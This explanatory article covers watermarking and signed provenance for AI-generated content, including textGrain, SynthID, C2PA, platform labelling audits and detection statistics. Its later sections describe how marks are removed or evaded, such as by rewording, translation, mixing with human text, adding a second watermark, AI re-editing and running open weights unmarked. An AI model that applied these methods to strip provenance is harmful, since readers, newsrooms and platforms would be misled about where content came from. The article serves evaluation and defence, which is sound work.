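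This result describes a limit for very long and predictable texts, so it does not predict detection rates for a typical page of prose. According to Rijo, OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. OpenAI also planned to add detail to its technical report and release the technology as open source. Meta's team had no access to the code in October, so it wrote its own version to test textGrain.

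### A speed-up that can weaken the mark

Providers can speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that fit its probabilities and replaces the first one that doesn't. The replacement also needs a watermark, but reusing the draft's keyed numbers would distort the word choice, because those numbers were already used to select the rejected token. A common solution is to use a second key for replacements. The detector has no record of which tokens are replacements, so it has to combine the scores from both keys, which weakens the signal.

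Sander and colleagues measured the effect on 200-token answers to everyday questions, at a false positive rate of 0.1% and with the variety of the answers held equal:

| Method | Detection, ordinary generation | Detection, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's procedure for textGrain reached 84% with speculative decoding, but produced 5% fewer tokens in each round of drafting. TextSeal2 avoids most of the loss by reusing the part of each keyed random number that the draft didn't use up. Meta ran these tests to compare its own method with rivals, and OpenAI's deployed settings may differ from those in Meta's version of textGrain. Still, the loss from a second key is large enough that a buyer should ask whether a provider measured its detection rate with its usual speed-ups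 on.

### Does watermarking make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement upset many users. Bergmann's IBM article *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (2026) mentions cancelled subscriptions and widely shared removal tools. It also notes that Google had applied the same technology to Gemini since 2024 with almost no controversy. Much of the anger was about being exposed as an AI user, but some critics objected that the writing would suffer. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, from the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, states the objection that a model should choose the word that best fits the meaning and tone, and that a watermark sacrifices some of that precision to show where the text came from.

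An unmarked model normally draws at random among the plausible words, rather than picking the best one as this objection assumes. Aaronson's method, SynthID-Text and textGrain keep each word's average probability the same, so a word that the model would almost never use remains just as rare. The objection is stronger against the green list, which moves probability from likely words to less likely ones. It would also apply to any provider that gave up the distortion-free property to make its mark easier to detect.

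The best evidence on how watermarking affects quality comes from Google DeepMind's live test. As Anthropic summarises it, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to a portion of Gemini's users and found no statistically significant difference between their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and those for the unmarked model. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same from its internal tests of Claude but gives no figures, and 樊 reports that OpenAI's Astra model showed no meaningful loss on several benchmarks with textGrain on.

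Ratings from ordinary users can miss small losses in quality. Most people probably wouldn't mark an answer down over one slightly worse adjective, and an average over all kinds of requests could hide a small loss in poetry or legal drafting. But there is no mathematical reason to expect such a loss from a distortion-free method, so the critics would need to show one, for example with a blind comparison by professional editors.

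*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two of the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's transparency code also rejected the complaint. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed.

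Bontcheva's explanation fits some methods better than others. With a distortion-free method, a short text is harder to detect than a long one, but its quality suffers no more. Quality would suffer if a provider strengthened the mark to make short texts detectable, for instance by raising the green-list bonus. A threshold of 200 tokens removes the reason to do that, but OpenAI's figures suggest that a detector may still miss about one psychology passage in five at that length.

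A distortion-free method is more likely to reduce the variety of answers than the quality of each one. Someone who asks for ten product names wants ten different names, and a fixed key can make them more alike even if each one is as good as before. Google's raters compared single answers, so they couldn't have detected this. To detect it, a provider would have to generate many answers to the same question under one key and measure how much they overlap.

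## Marking images, audio and video

A text watermark can only alter the choice of words. Images, audio and video have much more room for a watermark, because people don't notice slight changes to thousands of pixels or sound samples. They are also usually stored in files that can hold signed metadata. OpenAI and Google use both methods on images, because signed metadata can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, while a watermark is harder to lose but holds very little information.

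### How C2PA signs a file

Suppose ChatGPT generates a picture of a flooded street. To attach signed metadata, the software follows these steps, which C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out in detail:

1. Write a list of statements about the file, called assertions. One of them records that the file is newly created and gives its source as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the C2PA label for the output of a generative model.
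2. Compute a hash of the file and add it to the list. The metadata will itself be stored inside the file, so the hash skips the space reserved for it.
3. Refer to all the assertions in a single claim and sign the claim with a private key. Changing any assertion afterwards, including the hash, makes the check fail.
4. Pack the assertions, the claim and the signature into a unit called a manifest and embed it in the file.

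A program checks the file by recomputing the hash and testing the signature with the matching public key. It then checks the signer's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that meet its requirements.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes between two successful results. "Valid" means that the manifest and the content are intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on the trust list. A newsroom should look for "trusted", because anyone can create a key and sign a false statement with it. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme. The key normally belongs to the software or device, so the signature identifies OpenAI or a camera model rather than the person who used it.

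### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since someone with the key signed it, but not that the statements in the manifest are true. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in this protection. C2PA lets signers leave some parts of a file out of the hash for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS location, so the researchers were able to change the location in a signed photograph without breaking the signature. They also replaced timestamps without detection.

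In another case, a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

Some signatures also become invalid over time. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the signature check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed. An archive should therefore keep a record of the check with the file.

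Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Their findings matter most where someone uses a signature to prove that a photograph is genuine, and less for labelling AI images, because anyone who wants to hide an image's origin can delete the manifest.

People also delete manifests by accident. A screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the screen, so it lacks the original's manifest. Re-saving a picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA may drop the manifest, or keep it alongside altered data that no longer match the hash. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most upload routes also strip manifests.

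C2PA recommends treating files without a manifest cautiously in its deployment guidance, but says in its explainer that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely on whether it has one. The explainer's advice is more sensible because signing is optional and everyday handling strips manifests from genuine photographs too.

C2PA deals with lost manifests by keeping a copy online that can be found from the picture. A watermark in the picture can contain a reference to the stored copy, or software can search for the copy using a fingerprint, a code computed from what the picture looks like. This works only if somebody stores the manifest and the checking tool knows where to search.

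### Adding a watermark to the finished image

Google's image watermark, described by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, uses two neural networks. An encoder, f, makes small changes to a finished image, and a decoder, g, tests whether an image has those changes. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

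Here x is an image and τ is a random edit, such as cropping or compression. The first loss penalises the decoder for missing a mark after the edit, and the second for reporting a mark that isn't there. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked image below a limit ε. A higher limit allows a sturdier watermark, but people are more likely to see it.

The decoder can also read a message from the mark. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits (17 bytes) into a 512 by 512 pixel image, enough for an identification number but not for an editing history. After common edits, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly, or about one wrong bit for every two images. A single wrong bit can change an identification number, so a provider has to use some of the 136 bits for error correction.

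Detecting a watermark is easier than reading the message it carries. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit, including rotation, added noise and photo filters. When the strength of each edit varied at random, their decoder detected 99.98% of the marks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 90.62% for the best competing method. When each edit was at its most severe, their decoder still detected 99.72%.

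These edits imitate ordinary use rather than deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Google's team chose the edits and designed SynthID to withstand such changes, so the comparison may favour SynthID. Still, the result suggests that compression or a modest crop will rarely destroy the mark. In a separate test, with 10,000 human ratings for each method, SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any other method tested.

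### Hiding a watermark in the starting noise

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A provider can hide a pattern in the starting noise, and the finished picture will contain traces of it.

The best-known method is Tree-Ring, which Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, describe before proposing their own. It draws a ring pattern in the noise's Fourier transform, which represents the noise as a mixture of waves. The detector runs the diffusion process backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise, z. It then compares the Fourier transform of that noise, F(z), with the secret pattern W:

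d = (1/|M|) · Σ |Wᵢ − F(z)ᵢ|

The sum covers the area M that contains the rings, so d is the average difference between the two. A small value means the mark is probably present, but d is rarely zero because running the process backwards recovers the noise only approximately.

Tree-Ring uses the same pattern for every picture, so a match shows only that the mark is there. Some of its successors carry more information, such as Gaussian Shading, which can encode a user's number in the noise. Another method, PAI, computes the noise from a user's secret key and a timestamp, then uses the key to nudge the first few denoising steps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed PAI to settle ownership disputes, in which the provider tests whether a claimed key fits the picture (*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, 2026). Identifying an unknown user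 would be slower, because the backward run depends on the key and the provider would have to try keys one by one.

| | Trained encoder | Starting noise |
|---|---|---|
| Images it can mark | Any finished image | New images from a diffusion model |
| Effect on the output | Slight changes to pixels | Can be lossless, but may reduce variety |
| Detection | Run a decoder | Run the diffusion process backwards |
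| Information | 136 bits in SynthID-O | From a simple yes or no to a user's number |

Liu and colleagues argue that a mark in the noise is more robust because it becomes part of the picture's content. Google chose a trained encoder mainly for practical reasons. One encoder can mark the output of all its current and future models, whereas a method tied to the noise may need a different detector for each model. Google also expects to check images far more often than it marks them, so running a diffusion model backwards for every check would take a lot of computation. An encoder is better suited to checking millions of uploads, while a mark in the noise may suit a company that settles occasional disputes about its own model's images.

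### Audio and video

Providers can use the same two layers for sound and video. C2PA supports common formats such as MP3, WAV and MP4, as well as live video. SynthID adds an inaudible signal to audio and marks each frame of a video. A provider can mark the early part of a video or recording while the model is still generating the rest, so watermarking causes less delay than it does for a single image.

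Watermarks are harder to detect in short audio clips, as they are in short texts. OpenAI advises people to check clips of between 10 and 60 seconds, and warns that its tool may miss the watermark in a very short one. Mixed content is also harder to check. If somebody adds a watermarked synthetic voice to real footage, only the sound has a watermark, so a newsroom should check the soundtrack and the pictures separately. Gowal and colleagues list detecting watermarks in part of a file as future work.

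### Which companies add and check marks

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024. In May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It extended the watermark to audio on 31 July. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora.

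Google has also worked with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA on adopting SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). EU law now requires providers to add machine-readable marks, which gives other companies a reason to adopt a marking system.

OpenAI's public checking tool accepts images, audio and PDFs, and developers can build the same check into their own software. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, found such tools for only six of the thirteen companies it examined.

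### Do social platforms keep and show the marks?

Most people will never use a checking tool, so marks reach them mainly through labels on social platforms. Nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, say that they look for signals attached to AI content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Researchers have tested this by posting AI-generated files and counting the labels. In Indicator's first audit, published in October 2025, five platforms labelled only 169 of 516 posts (33%). Two later audits found higher rates on most platforms:

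| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 files (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The March audit used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The September audit, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), used 17 files from ten tools. The audits are therefore hard to compare, and 17 files per platform allow only rough estimates. Instagram's rise is probably too large to be chance, but chance may explain the smaller differences.

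Some failures happened because platforms looked for the wrong kind of metadata. In March, Meta's tools recorded AI origin in an ordinary photo metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA manifests. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, inferred from the results that Instagram read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both but missed Google's images, because Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA.

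Similar gaps remained in September, when 15 of the 17 files had machine-readable signals. All four platforms labelled every file from Google's Gemini. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, although it says it reads C2PA metadata.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posted files where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still detect their watermarks, which is good evidence for pairing the two layers. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signed metadata to the files it had labelled, so the label could follow a file to another site.

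Labels are less common on material that ordinary users post. The same team collected 10,722 posts, mostly on subjects such as war and elections, and examined 500 by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some of the deepfakes may have lost their marks before anyone posted them, or come from tools that add none, so platforms aren't necessarily to blame for all the missing labels.

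### One image from ChatGPT to a news desk

Suppose someone sends the picture of the flooded street to a friend through a messaging app, and the friend passes a screenshot to a newspaper. The platform audits didn't cover messaging apps, so the second and third rows below are inferences from how the two layers work.

| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT generates the picture | Present | Present |
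| The user sends the original file and the app leaves it unchanged | Survives | Survives |
| The app compresses the picture instead | Probably lost | Probably survives |
| The friend takes a screenshot and trims the edges | Lost | Probably survives, unless the crop is severe |
| The news desk checks the screenshot | C2PA's tool finds no manifest | OpenAI's tool probably detects SynthID |

If OpenAI's tool detects the watermark, the news desk learns that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture. The watermark doesn't show who made the picture, when they made it, or how much the tool changed, so the desk still can't tell whether ChatGPT generated the flood or only brightened a real photograph. The desk should ask for the original file. If the file's manifest is intact, it should show whether the software created the picture from nothing or opened an existing one for editing.

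## Testing whether a mark survives editing and removal

A screenshot is a fairly mild test of a watermark. People also reword, translate and retouch content before anyone checks it, and some try to erase the mark. A provider's headline detection rate usually applies to untouched or lightly edited content, so a buyer needs separate results for each type of change.

| Class of change | Text | Pictures, sound and video |
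|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling | Copying, quoting part of an answer | Compression, resizing, screenshots |
| Careless editing | Swapping words, rewording, translating | Filters, heavy crops, AI "enhance" tools |
| Deliberate removal, method unknown | General rewriting meant to defeat any mark | General-purpose removal tools |
| Deliberate removal, method known | An attack built for one watermark | An attack built for one watermark |

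The tester should fix the false positive rate before starting and keep it the same for all four classes. Otherwise a mark can appear to survive editing only because someone loosened the detector's threshold. The unmarked items should go through the same edits as the marked ones, since editing might change how often the detector raises a false alarm. The test also needs many unmarked items. If a detector flags none of 300, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

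Every test also needs a measure of quality, because anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the content. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same edit, with the same random settings, to a marked and an unmarked copy of each picture. Comparing the two results separates the damage done by the watermark from that done by the edit. For deliberate removal, the tester should instead compare the marked original with the final version to see how much quality was lost in the attack.

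The tester should count successes item by item. If a removal tool erases the mark from half of a set of pictures and preserves the quality of only the other half, multiplying the two rates gives a 25% success rate, but the tool never does both to the same picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese make this point in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) and count only pictures that meet every condition.

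### Why a few changed words do so much damage

Suppose a text watermark's choice of each token depends on the h tokens before it. The detector can reconstruct a choice only if that token and all h tokens before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces a share r of the tokens at random, the share of choices that survive is about

(1 − r)^(h+1)

The other positions look like unmarked text and add nothing to the signal on average. The excess of green tokens over chance therefore shrinks to this share of its original value. The random variation stays the same, so the z-score shrinks by the same factor. With r = 0.25 and h = 4, about 24% of the signal remains. A text that scored 4.9 before editing would score about 1.2, and roughly one unmarked text in nine scores at least that high.

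This illustration is idealised, since real edits often come in clusters. If somebody rewrites one block of 50 tokens in a 200-token text, the detector loses those 50 positions and the next four. About 73% of the signal remains, which gives a score of about 3.6. The same amount of editing weakens the signal far more when it is spread through the text.

A designer could make h smaller, but shorter contexts repeat more often. This repetition leaves fewer positions to mark and gives an outsider more chances to learn which words the key makes more likely.

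Detection fell similarly steeply in OpenAI's tests of textGrain. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. The initial 92% is slightly below the 95% OpenAI reported for psychology passages of this length, so the editing test probably used different passages or settings. Luis A. (2026), in *Tus textos de ChatGPT tendrán una huella invisible que podrán delatarte*, cautions that the figures come from one evaluation and may not apply to other documents.

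The formula can be compared with these results by making some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the false positive rate is 1%, scores follow a bell curve, every passage starts with the same strength of signal, and each replaced word counts as one token. Starting from 92% detection, the formula then predicts:

| Words replaced | If each choice involves 5 tokens | If each choice involves 3 tokens | OpenAI's result |
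|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 65% | 66% |
| 25% | 7% | 23% | 17% |

The three-token version fits fairly well, which suggests that the basic explanation is right and that a watermark can fade quickly without anybody trying to remove it. The fit doesn't establish how many tokens textGrain uses, because passages differ in strength and many words contain more than one token.

### Rewording, translation and mixing

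Translation replaces practically every token, so none of the formula's signal remains. Rewording can preserve some phrases, and how much of the signal survives depends on how long the untouched stretches are. Rijo says textGrain's signal mostly disappears under either change. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that detection of SynthID-Text dropped sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by the United Nations University, Claude's mark may not survive in text that is "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated, or mixed into other writing."

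Mixing marked text with human writing can hide a watermark without changing any marked words. If the 200-token text with 30 more green tokens than chance would produce is placed in 1,000 tokens of human writing, the excess is still 30 on average. But the standard deviation rises from 6.12 to 15, so the score falls from 4.9 to 2.0. Testing shorter stretches separately would help, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the tester has to set the false positive rate for the whole document.

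A long text can lose a larger share of its watermark and still be detectable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model an edited text as one in which a share ε of the positions keeps the mark and the rest look unmarked. With n tokens, and with Δ again the chance that the model departs from its most likely token, textGrain is in principle detectable if

ε × Δ is well above 1/√n

whereas Aaronson's method requires only that

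ε² × Δ is well above 1/n

For 10,000 tokens of fairly predictable text, with Δ = 0.1, these limits imply that the share that must survive is on the order of 10% for textGrain and 3% for Aaronson's method. When the model has plenty of choice, both limits are around 1%. The theory gives only orders of magnitude, but it suggests that textGrain's disadvantage on edited text comes from the predictability of the original text rather than from the editing.

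A better detector could recover some of the loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that the detector in OpenAI's technical report isn't the most efficient possible, and they propose another that works without information about how much of the text was edited. A test report should therefore name the version of the detector as well as the watermark.

One proposed remedy is to put the signal in the meaning rather than the individual words. The SynthID-Text study adds a meaning-based component, which it calls SynGuard, to Google's method to make the mark more resistant to synonyms and paraphrasing. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's report, told 樊 that meaning-based watermarks and detectors that combine several signals are both promising but face considerable technical difficulties. One likely difficulty is that a short factual answer can be worded in many ways but has little room for different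 ideas.

### Should attackers be able to use the detector?

OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Li explained to 樊 that with unlimited access, an attacker could keep rewording a text and resubmitting it until the detector no longer found the mark. He thinks any wider release should limit who can use the detector and how often. Testers should therefore attempt deliberate removal both with and without access to the detector, and record how many attempts the attacker gets.

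OpenAI's and Google's public image checkers let an attacker confirm that a removal attempt has worked. A limit on repeated checks would slow trial and error, though someone with many accounts could partly avoid the limit.

Keeping the detector private doesn't prevent removal, because an attacker can rewrite the whole text without being sure whether any signal remains. Li thinks textGrain mainly deters people from copying and pasting AI text unchanged, and does little against careful rewriting. The United Nations University also cites an attack tailored to one family of text watermarks, presented at a 2025 machine learning conference. It removed most of the mark while keeping the text's meaning. For the last class in the test plan, a buyer should therefore ask for results from attackers who have read the method's technical paper.

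### AI editing and second watermarks on images

A trained image watermark normally survives compression and modest crops, as Google's tests of SynthID showed. AI editing is a harder test because the tool may redraw the whole picture, including parts that look unchanged.

Many AI editors add noise to a compressed representation of the picture and then use a diffusion model to produce a clean image. The model learns to restore faces, objects and textures, but a faint hidden pattern looks much like the noise it learns to remove. Gu and colleagues express the problem as a ratio of signal to noise. In simplified form, it is

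s × a / (1 − a)

where s measures the watermark's original strength and a is the share of the original signal's power that remains once the editor has added noise. At a = 0.9 the ratio is 9s, but at a = 0.1 it is only about 0.11s, a fall of roughly eightyfold. Gu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of pixel watermarks, the information left about the hidden message approaches zero as the edit gets stronger. The proof doesn't establish how much a particular commercial editor damages a particular watermark, which somebody has to measure.

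*Vanishing Watermarks* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well three watermarks, StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE, survived AI editing in tests on 500 photographs. All three are designed to withstand ordinary changes such as compression and noise. After AI editing, the decoders recovered almost none of the hidden messages, although the pictures looked much the same. The result applies to accidental as well as deliberate removal, since someone who only wants an app to refresh a picture could erase its watermark without knowing it was there.

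The near-zero result needs independent confirmation because two members of the team also worked on Gu and colleagues' paper, which describes its results tables as hypothetical. Still, the result agrees with the theory. If it is confirmed, AI editing would also stop C2PA's tools from using a watermark's message to recover a picture's lost metadata.

Adding a second watermark can also suppress the first. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, tested eight existing watermarks against six added ones on two sets of images, measuring detection at a 1% false positive rate. At least one added watermark reduced detection to near zero for five of the eight: StegaStamp, Pixel Seal, Video Seal, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature. WAM's results varied widely from image to image. The two most robust, RoSteALS and ZoDiac, never fell below 50% detection under any single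 added watermark.

Adding a watermark also did less than half as much damage to the pictures as the strongest removal methods in an established benchmark, based on a combined score of eight image-quality measures. A quality requirement alone therefore would not have stopped these attacks.

An image watermark that carries a message can fail even if some trace of it remains. Bulychev and colleagues' full procedure reduced the share of message bits decoded correctly by 25% to 48%. Random guessing gets half the bits right, so a 48% drop from near-perfect accuracy leaves almost no information. Even a 25% drop is too large for typical error correction, which stops working when accuracy falls below about 90%. The watermark that the procedure added usually remained readable, which also creates conflicting ownership claims.

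Hiding which watermark a provider uses may offer little protection. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the method from the picture alone, with 87.8% to 95.3% accuracy. An attacker who knows the method can choose an approach suited to it, which moves the attack from the third class in the test plan to the fourth. But the classifier had examples of those methods, and an unpublished one might be harder to recognise. SynthID wasn't among the eight methods, so these figures don't indicate how well Google's watermark would hold up.

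### Removal can leave its own traces

Someone who removes a watermark from a fake photograph usually wants it to pass as an ordinary picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore tested whether software can recognise pictures that have been through a removal tool, and published their results in May 2026. They trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each detector recognised at least 99% of the pictures its method had produced. A single detector trained on all six methods recognised 97.62%.

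When each picture had to meet all the conditions at once, only one of the 750 produced by five of the methods passed. It had lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the detector for removal traces. Most earlier studies checked only the first two conditions, so they may have counted many removals as successful even though an investigator could still have flagged the pictures.

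The detectors might have learned to recognise file formats or AI processing in general. Goonatilake and Ateniese made this less likely by standardising the files, applying ordinary edits to pictures in both groups, and running extra tests with lighter forms of AI processing. But each detector was trained on examples from the removal methods it was tested on, so the tests don't show that it would recognise a method it had never seen.

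The attacker can also adapt. In one test, Goonatilake and Ateniese altered the output of one removal method to fool an existing detector, and 99.97% of the pictures got past its usual decision threshold. A newly trained detector then separated those pictures from clean ones perfectly. This favours a defender who can obtain examples of the new attack and retrain, but not a newsroom that installs a detector and never updates it.

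Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, in an idealised model, a mark can be removed without leaving traces. The remover keeps the content of a picture and replaces the remaining detail with detail drawn from exactly the same distribution as in clean pictures, so its output is statistically identical to clean pictures. Current tools are far from this ideal, but better image generators could bring them closer.

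A removal trace also has a narrower meaning than a watermark. The detectors were trained on pictures that had been through a removal tool, including many that never had a watermark, so a positive result is evidence that somebody used such a tool, not that an AI generated the picture.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can always remove a watermark without lowering the quality of the content. Goonatilake and Ateniese describe the attack as a random walk, a long series of small changes in which the attacker keeps only those that preserve quality. The argument has four premises:

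1. The attacker can judge whether a changed version is still good enough.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often.
3. A long enough series of these changes can reach any other good version, and eventually leaves almost no trace of the starting point.
4. The detector rarely flags good content that somebody produced without the key.

The conclusion follows from the last two. Let α be the detector's false positive rate on the versions that the walk reaches in the long run, averaged over possible keys. Let δ measure how far the walk still is from that long-run mix of versions. The attacker never uses the key, so the mix doesn't depend on it, and

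chance of detection ≤ α + δ

If α is 1% and δ is 2%, the detector finds the mark at most 3% of the time. The theorem holds even if the attacker doesn't know how the watermark works and has no access to the detector.

The first premise is realistic for much everyday content. A person can judge a holiday picture, and a language model can compare two versions of a product description. The premise is less realistic for a legal contract or a medical explanation, where a small change can introduce an error that the judge misses, so the attacker may end up with a bad version.

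An attack that preserves quality may also change the content. Many small changes might turn an essay on the causes of the First World War into a different essay of equal quality, which would probably suit a student who only needs something to hand in. A forger who needs a picture of a particular politician in a particular room has much less freedom, because the attack would have to preserve those details as well as the general quality. The more details it has to preserve, the fewer versions it can reach.

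This restriction affects the second and third premises too. Most sentences have many acceptable alternatives, but a short proof or a line of code may have very few, and it may be impossible to reach some of them through small changes without passing through a bad version. But content with so few alternatives often carries little watermark, so a provider can't rely on this limitation to protect its watermarks from removal.

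The theorem also doesn't guarantee that removal is quick, because the walk may need a great many changes, each with its own quality check. A watermark can be useful if removing it takes more effort than it is worth to the attacker, and most people who repost AI content probably won't try to remove it. Goonatilake and Ateniese accept the theorem but still see a use for watermarks in screening and moderation, especially against less capable attackers.

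The six removal methods tested included an image version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, which left recognisable traces like the others. The theorem is about defeating the watermark's own detector, so this result doesn't contradict it. An attacker can meet the theorem's definition of success and still fail to pass the picture off as ordinary.

Relaxing the fourth premise wouldn't help the provider. A detector that flags a lot of unmarked content could still flag the attacked version, but the flag would no longer be good evidence of where the content came from.

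### Open-weight models don't need a removal attack

A person who runs an open-weight model can avoid most text watermarks without editing anything. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, describes a version of Aaronson's method. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, its detector found the mark in 91% to 95% of 256-token answers, and computer-checked proofs support the method's mathematical guarantees. But the generating software adds the watermark, so anyone who runs the same weights with ordinary software gets unmarked text.

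The same is true of textGrain. OpenAI's planned open-source release would help other providers adopt it but wouldn't require anyone who downloads a model to switch it on.

Putting the mark in the weights prevents this easy workaround. The developer trains the model to give higher probability to the words a watermark would have favoured, so ordinary text-generation software produces marked text. This would probably work for users who run the model unmodified and don't care whether its output is marked.

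A mark in the weights can still fade when someone changes the weights. Fine-tuning a model for customer service, for example, alters its word choices and may weaken the watermark by accident. Someone who wants to remove the mark can train the model on unmarked text, and no design can stop someone who can train an equally good model from scratch. Permanence can therefore be guaranteed only against attackers with limited data, skill or computing power.

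Retraining a model on unmarked text to remove its mark is probably easier than restoring dangerous knowledge that a developer filtered out, because ordinary text is free and plentiful while specialist hazardous material may not be. A developer who relies on a mark in the weights should test it after ordinary fine-tuning, after compressing the weights to run on smaller computers, and after retraining meant to remove it. For each test, the developer should report the detection rate on new text at a fixed false positive rate and how well the altered model still performs its usual tasks.

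## Reading a detection: false alarms and forged marks

A genuine detection shows only that the marked model probably handled the content at some point. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise or convert their own work. A novelist who has Claude translate her book will probably get a strongly marked text, although the story is hers. Someone may also have changed the text after the model wrote it.

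In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026) compares a watermark to a car's registration, which identifies the registered keeper but not who was driving at the time of an accident. A watermark doesn't show who wrote the text, who directed the prompts or what they intended. Edwards, a law professor, expects lawyers to argue that a missing watermark does or doesn't prove that evidence is fake, depending on which argument helps their client.

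A detection doesn't normally identify the user either. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and Anthropic says that Claude's watermark contains no identifying information. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) says that outsiders can't confirm such assurances. A provider that gave each customer a different key could identify the customer by checking which key matched, and the text would look no different.

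A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since an AI-written text may have no watermark or one too weak to detect.

### How many positives are right?

The share of positives that are right depends on how common marked passages are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. If a share π of the passages is marked, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then

share of positives that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

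OpenAI reports that textGrain detects about 80% of marked 200-token psychology passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 such passages, of which 1,000 are marked. The detector flags 800 of these and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about 90% of the flagged passages are marked. If 100 are marked instead, it flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 99 others, so only about 45% of the flagged passages are marked.

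The publisher could use a stricter threshold or check longer passages:

| Passage length | False positive rate | Marked passages missed | Positives that are right, 10% marked | Positives that are right, 1% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1% | 20% | 90% | 45% |
| 200 tokens | 0.1% | about 47% | 98% | 84% |
| 400 tokens | 1% | 5% | 91% | 49% |
| 400 tokens | 0.1% | about 19% | 99% | 89% |

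The rows at 1% use OpenAI's detection rates. The rows at 0.1% are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve and all passages of the same length carry an equally strong signal. Longer passages barely help unless the publisher also uses a stricter threshold, because the number of false alarms otherwise stays the same. Longer passages let the publisher do this without missing nearly half of the marked passages.

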